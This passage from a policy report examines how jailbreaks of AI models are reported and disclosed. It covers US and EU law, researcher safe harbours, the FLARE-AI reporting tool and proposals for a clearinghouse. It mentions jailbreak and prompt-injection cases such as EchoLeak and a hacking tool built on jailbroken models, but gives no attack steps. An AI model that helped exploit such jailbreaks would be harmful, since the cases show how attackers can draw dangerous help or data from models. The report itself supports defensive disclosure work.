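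Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. It also requires yearly independent audits, the first such requirement in the country, according to a July issue of disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). An auditor might ask how a company handles jailbreak reports even if none counts as an incident. The law takes effect in 2028.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents. The Act defines these as events that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One death is enough, so the threshold is much lower than California's. The word "indirectly" fits jailbreaks, where harm usually requires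 a person to act on the model's answer. The definition does not cover a jailbreak with no known consequences.

The code of practice of July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It also gives regulators another way to learn about serious jailbreaks that have not caused harm. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model's safety, and they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might undermine that case. But the company is the first to judge whether it does, and OpenAI and Anthropic could answer that they never assumed their safeguards were perfect.

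The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties are separate from those for general-purpose models.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including the maker's own servers if the product needs them to work. It probably covers a chatbot's phone app, but generally not a chatbot that people use only through a website. Its reporting duty also applies to products already on the market (*Policy Pulse*, May 2026).

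Makers must report an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one for which there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A jailbreak that only researchers have used doesn't meet this definition. If a criminal has used one, the maker must report it only if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. That looks broad enough to include jailbreaks, but a company could argue that the user never broke into anything and only got a bad answer. A case like the hacking tool that Trim built on jailbroken Claude models would test that argument. A prompt injection like EchoLeak would more clearly qualify if attackers had used it, because they would have taken data from somebody else's system.

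### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act even when no catastrophe has occurred. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

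The documents could show how many jailbreak reports each company received, how long the fixes took, and whether its public claims about safeguards matched its internal results. If they didn't, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers.

The FTC has also acted against poor handling of reports. In 2013 it charged the phone maker HTC partly because HTC had no process for receiving reports of flaws from outside researchers. A similar settlement with an AI company could require an official channel for reporting jailbreaks. But the two companies known to have received subpoenas are the same two that Barton-Cooper and Gleave say have such a channel. The inquiry may also end without charges, in which case the public might never see the documents.

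### Account bans and computer-misuse law

The most likely penalty for researchers who test without permission is a closed account, because a company can enforce its usage policy without going to court. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), academics said that a ban could also end other research that relied on the same account. An industry group added that researchers feared suspension without a chance to appeal.

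Researchers could also be sued or prosecuted, which is less likely but more frightening. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to information on a computer don't break this law merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose. The ruling helps a researcher who types prompts into an ordinary account, but someone who opens a new account after a ban, or gets a jailbroken agent to fetch another customer's data, has a weaker defence.

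Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind courts, private companies that sue, or states with their own computer-crime laws. HackerOne (2025) told the government that the policy also doesn't explicitly cover AI tests for toxic content and other harms outside security. A researcher who gets an AI assistant to leak emails therefore has clearer protection than one who gets it to produce racist abuse.

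A pending appeal, *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, could also affect researchers who use AI agents. The court must decide whether an agent breaks the law when it logs in to Amazon with a customer's own password against Amazon's wishes. According to a July summary of his analysis in *Policy Pulse*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr would treat the agent as standing in for the customer but considers the question unsettled.

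British researchers have less protection than American ones. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, and campaigners say the one under discussion is too narrow to cover bug-bounty work.

### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the government grants exemptions. Several current ones cover "jailbreaking" in the older sense of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone or television.

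In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Opponents, including groups representing copyright owners, argued that the request was too broad and that companies' terms of use were the real obstacle.

The Copyright Office largely agreed with the last point. It accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but recommended refusing the exemption because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own online services, which an exemption wouldn't change. It also thought section 1201 probably didn't apply to the research. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security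 Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

Researchers did not get the exemption, but the Copyright Office's interpretation of the law helps them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, interprets the ruling as confirming that jailbreak prompts and prompt injection don't violate section 1201 by themselves. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, also concluded in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had reduced researchers' legal risk. A judge could still disagree with the Copyright Office.

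The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The exemption for good-faith security research is listed among the office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue until October 2030. The office has sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions, along with the medical device exemption, into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March 2027.

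*Policy Pulse* reported in May that researchers wanted to try again for an AI exemption. To show that they need one, they would have to argue that their work may be illegal circumvention, which the office has already said is unlikely.

### What safe harbours cover

In its bug bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in good faith under its rules. It excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks people to report them by email instead. It isn't clear whether the promise covers people who report jailbreaks this way, since the programme concerns flaws in infrastructure and code. Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. Researchers must also obey all applicable laws, which limits the value of the promise to people who want protection because the law is uncertain. The policy includes no promise to keep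 their accounts open.

HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue over good-faith testing, to waive conflicting terms of service for that testing, and to support the researcher if a third party sues. The field for this safe harbour is empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May policy.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and others, had proposed broader protections in March 2024. Companies would promise not to sue researchers over good-faith research and not to close their accounts for it. The second promise is much harder to keep. If an account sends 500 questions about nerve agents, the company can wait to see whether the person reports a flaw before deciding whether to sue. But it has to decide whether to close the account while the questions are still arriving, and a terrorist could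 claim to be a researcher.

Under the proposal, independent bodies such as universities would vet researchers in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic currently choose the testers for their biology bounties themselves. The proposal would also give people who lose their accounts a fair way to appeal. Vetting would help academics more than hobbyists such as Pliny, who have no institution to vouch for them.

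## Who could coordinate jailbreak reports that affect several companies?

Most reporting laws apply only after a jailbreak has hurt somebody, so it is usually up to the person who finds one to warn every company with a vulnerable model. That is hard to do. In an invented example, a researcher discovers on 1 October that disguising requests in a certain way gets detailed hacking help from the chatbots of three developers, Alder, Brook and Cairn. Each company needs its own fix.

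Suppose the researcher tells only Alder. Alder trains a new classifier in ten days, and a month later the researcher publishes the technique, believing the problem is solved. Brook and Cairn find out at the same time as the attackers. If the researcher had signed Alder's NDA, the researcher would not have published, but Brook's and Cairn's models would have stayed vulnerable until somebody else found the technique.

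Now suppose the researcher tries to tell all three, but needs two weeks to find the right person at Brook and another two to find one at Cairn. Alder has agreed to a 60-day embargo that ends on 30 November, which gives Cairn only 32 days. Giving Cairn its own 60 days would delay publication until 28 December, long after Alder has fixed its model.

Even if all three companies hear about the jailbreak on the first day, Alder may finish its fix first and publish a blog post about the new defence. A skilled attacker could work out the technique from the post and use it on Brook and Cairn.

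The researcher also can't warn a fourth company whose model they never tried. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised on a new reporting system, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model is "not looking across all the vendors", or at the firms that build products on their models. A coordinator could test the technique on more models, tell all the companies on the same day and get them to agree on a date.

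### Four existing arrangements

CERT/CC comes closest to doing this job. It has no members, and anyone can report a flaw in any company's product, even anonymously. In 2019 it published a note about a way to fool Cylance's AI malware detector, although Cattell and colleagues point out that the flaw never got a CVE number. Its 2025 note on two jailbreaks is the best public evidence that it can handle a case like the invented one, but despite its experience, it didn't manage to warn all the companies affected by those jailbreaks at once. It also can't make a company reply. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers know less about such coordinators than software security experts do.

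The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement for its member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Members may be sharing reports privately, which would be sensible while a jailbreak is unfixed, but they could publish a yearly count of the reports they share without helping attackers.

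The third arrangement is Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026. The executive order behind it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury to form it with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches.

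That wording describes bugs in ordinary software, which AI models now find in large numbers, and doesn't mention jailbreaks of the models themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) also describes Gold Eagle as using AI models to find vulnerabilities faster. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to take part in Gold Eagle, but its promise to notify officials of significant jailbreaks was separate. Gold Eagle might accept a jailbreak report, but the order doesn't require it to.

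When it launched Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but named no companies. One known participant is WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

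The newest arrangement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A jailbreak that has hurt nobody may not count as a serious incident. The signatories have had less than a month to send any alerts. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so if Brook in the invented case were Google, the Call wouldn't oblige anyone to warn it.

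### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a free, open-source system that aims to let a researcher write one report and send it to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues started by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

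The form has eight steps and starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The researcher in the invented case would answer no, yes and no to the three questions. Answering yes to the second brings up further questions about malicious use, which other reporters don't see. Answering yes to the third stops the ordinary process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.

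Only six fields are compulsory, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's own form, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. Developers told the team that they need to know a model's version and how the reporter reached it, as well as its name, because the same model can behave differently in the company's app and in another firm's product. When the researcher selects the models from Alder, Brook and Cairn, FLARE-AI links to the policies that the jailbreak may violate and suggests who should receive the report.

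FLARE-AI then produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The researcher can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, so an attacker can't get every unfixed jailbreak by breaking into one server.

One of the destinations is VINCE, the online platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Specialists at CERT/CC and a related AI security team review each report. If they think it worthwhile, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with firms that use the models in their own products. McIlvenny says they can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. The link to VINCE matters because FLARE-AI itself only delivers the report. It doesn't check whether the jailbreak works, settle a publication date or stop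 Alder from publishing early.

FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients for a report, and these can include public incident databases. If the jailbreak hasn't been fixed, the researcher should probably remove those databases and add them back after the fix.

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is still limited. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of the security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained about confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. This shows that people could use the form, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

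FLARE-AI was also still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026. The paper describes automatic delivery to dozens of organisations, but at launch only a few had agreed to receive reports. For the rest, the system produced a file and a list of places to send it. Neither the paper nor the launch post gives the number of reports from the public. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said the project was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to engage.

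Easier reporting could also create more work for companies. A dubious screenshot that once reached one company could reach twelve, and each would have to check it. A coordinator that tested reports before passing them on would spare the companies this duplicate work.

### From a disputed flaw to a shared report

FLARE-AI grew out of two earlier proposals. Cattell and colleagues published the first, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in 2024. It mainly concerned disputes between a reporter and a single developer. They defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Developers would have to state the intent and scope in an extended model card, and add common uses they hadn't foreseen. An automated process would help reproduce each reported problem, an independent panel would settle disagreements, and a public catalogue modelled on CVE would list the flaws.

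The 2024 DEF CON contest tested several of these ideas, including the panel. But all the participants attacked one model from one developer, so it couldn't test how to coordinate reports of a flaw that several companies share.

In a 2025 post about a paper that grew out of a 2024 workshop, Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standardised reports to everyone affected by a jailbreak. Bugcrowd, whose business is handling such reports, praised the idea and expected the centre to manage publication dates as well.

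FLARE-AI provides the standard report and some of the routing, but not the staff such a centre would need or the panel from the 2024 proposal. Under the 2024 definition, developers could reduce what counted as a flaw by promising less. FLARE-AI closed that loophole by also counting violations of implicit policies, so Cairn couldn't dismiss the jailbreak just because its documents never promised to refuse hacking requests.

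### An independent clearinghouse or a government one?

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 would provide the missing staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation, while CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process inside the US government.

| | Barton-Cooper and Gleave | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Users and outside researchers, after identity checks | Not specified |
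| Who checks the jailbreak | The organisation, with outside specialists | CAISI and the NSA, which also try variants on other companies' models |
| Who hears about it | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time | US government agencies; no set procedure for warning developers |
| Who decides on publication | The organisation sets a limited embargo, then helps the researcher publish | The agencies authorise it |
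| What the researcher gets | Credit and a bounty | Not specified |

Each plan would also use a common scale for severity. CNAS would add monthly meetings where developers and officials discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. These would help the government keep up with the subject, but they are too infrequent for warning Brook and Cairn about a particular jailbreak.

Funding is a weakness of both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have developers pay for the bounties, but they don't explain who would pay for the staff, the specialists and the computing needed to test many models. If developers paid for everything, a developer that disliked a rating could threaten to leave. A fixed fee over several years would reduce that risk. CAISI and the NSA already have staff who test models, so the government could probably start sooner. But CNAS doesn't propose a budget, and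 Congress can cut an agency's funding. The executive order makes even Gold Eagle subject to available funds.

The government's plan has the bigger problem with trust. In June a private warning about Fable 5 led to an order that took the model offline, so a company that shares a jailbreak with the NSA now has to consider that it may lose its product. Foreign researchers and developers may not want to deal with an American intelligence agency at all. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, sent CERT/CC a statement about the 2025 jailbreaks, but it might not have sent one to the NSA.

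Secrecy about the current programmes makes this harder. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for records that included the terms on which AI companies take part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records and would release none of them. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Companies would find it easier to trust the clearinghouse if they could read the terms first.

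An independent body would also have to earn trust, since it would tell rivals about each other's weaknesses. Companies that share such information may worry about competition law and lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection from both, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, warned in September that the act would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. Because the act was written for cyber threats, it also may not cover a jailbreak that produces advice on growing a pathogen.

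Either the NSA or an independent body would be a tempting target for spies and criminals, because it would hold working jailbreaks for several companies' models. The independent body might also host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. The NSA has more practice at keeping secrets, but an independent body could limit the damage from a breach by splitting up the material. Developers need the technique to block it, but they don't need another model's full answer about a weapon. That answer could stay with the few specialists who check its accuracy.

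The government has a clear advantage when a company refuses to act. Under CNAS's proposal, it could limit a model to users with verified identities or cut off public access, as the order on Fable 5 effectively did, though the legal basis for that order is disputed. An independent clearinghouse could only publish, and it couldn't responsibly publish the technique for a dangerous jailbreak. It could still announce that Cairn had left a serious jailbreak unfixed for 90 days while Alder and Brook had fixed theirs in two weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that regulators could later use the clearinghouse's work to set compulsory deadlines.

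For the invented case, the independent plan is better because it would warn all three companies at once and let the researcher publish eventually. Government testers would be most useful for the few jailbreaks that produce answers too dangerous for outside specialists to handle, or when a company ignores the warning. The plans are compatible, since the independent body would notify governments anyway. CERT/CC and CISA already divide the work on ordinary software flaws in a similar way. CISA runs the government's disclosure programme and uses CERT/CC's platform to reach the companies.
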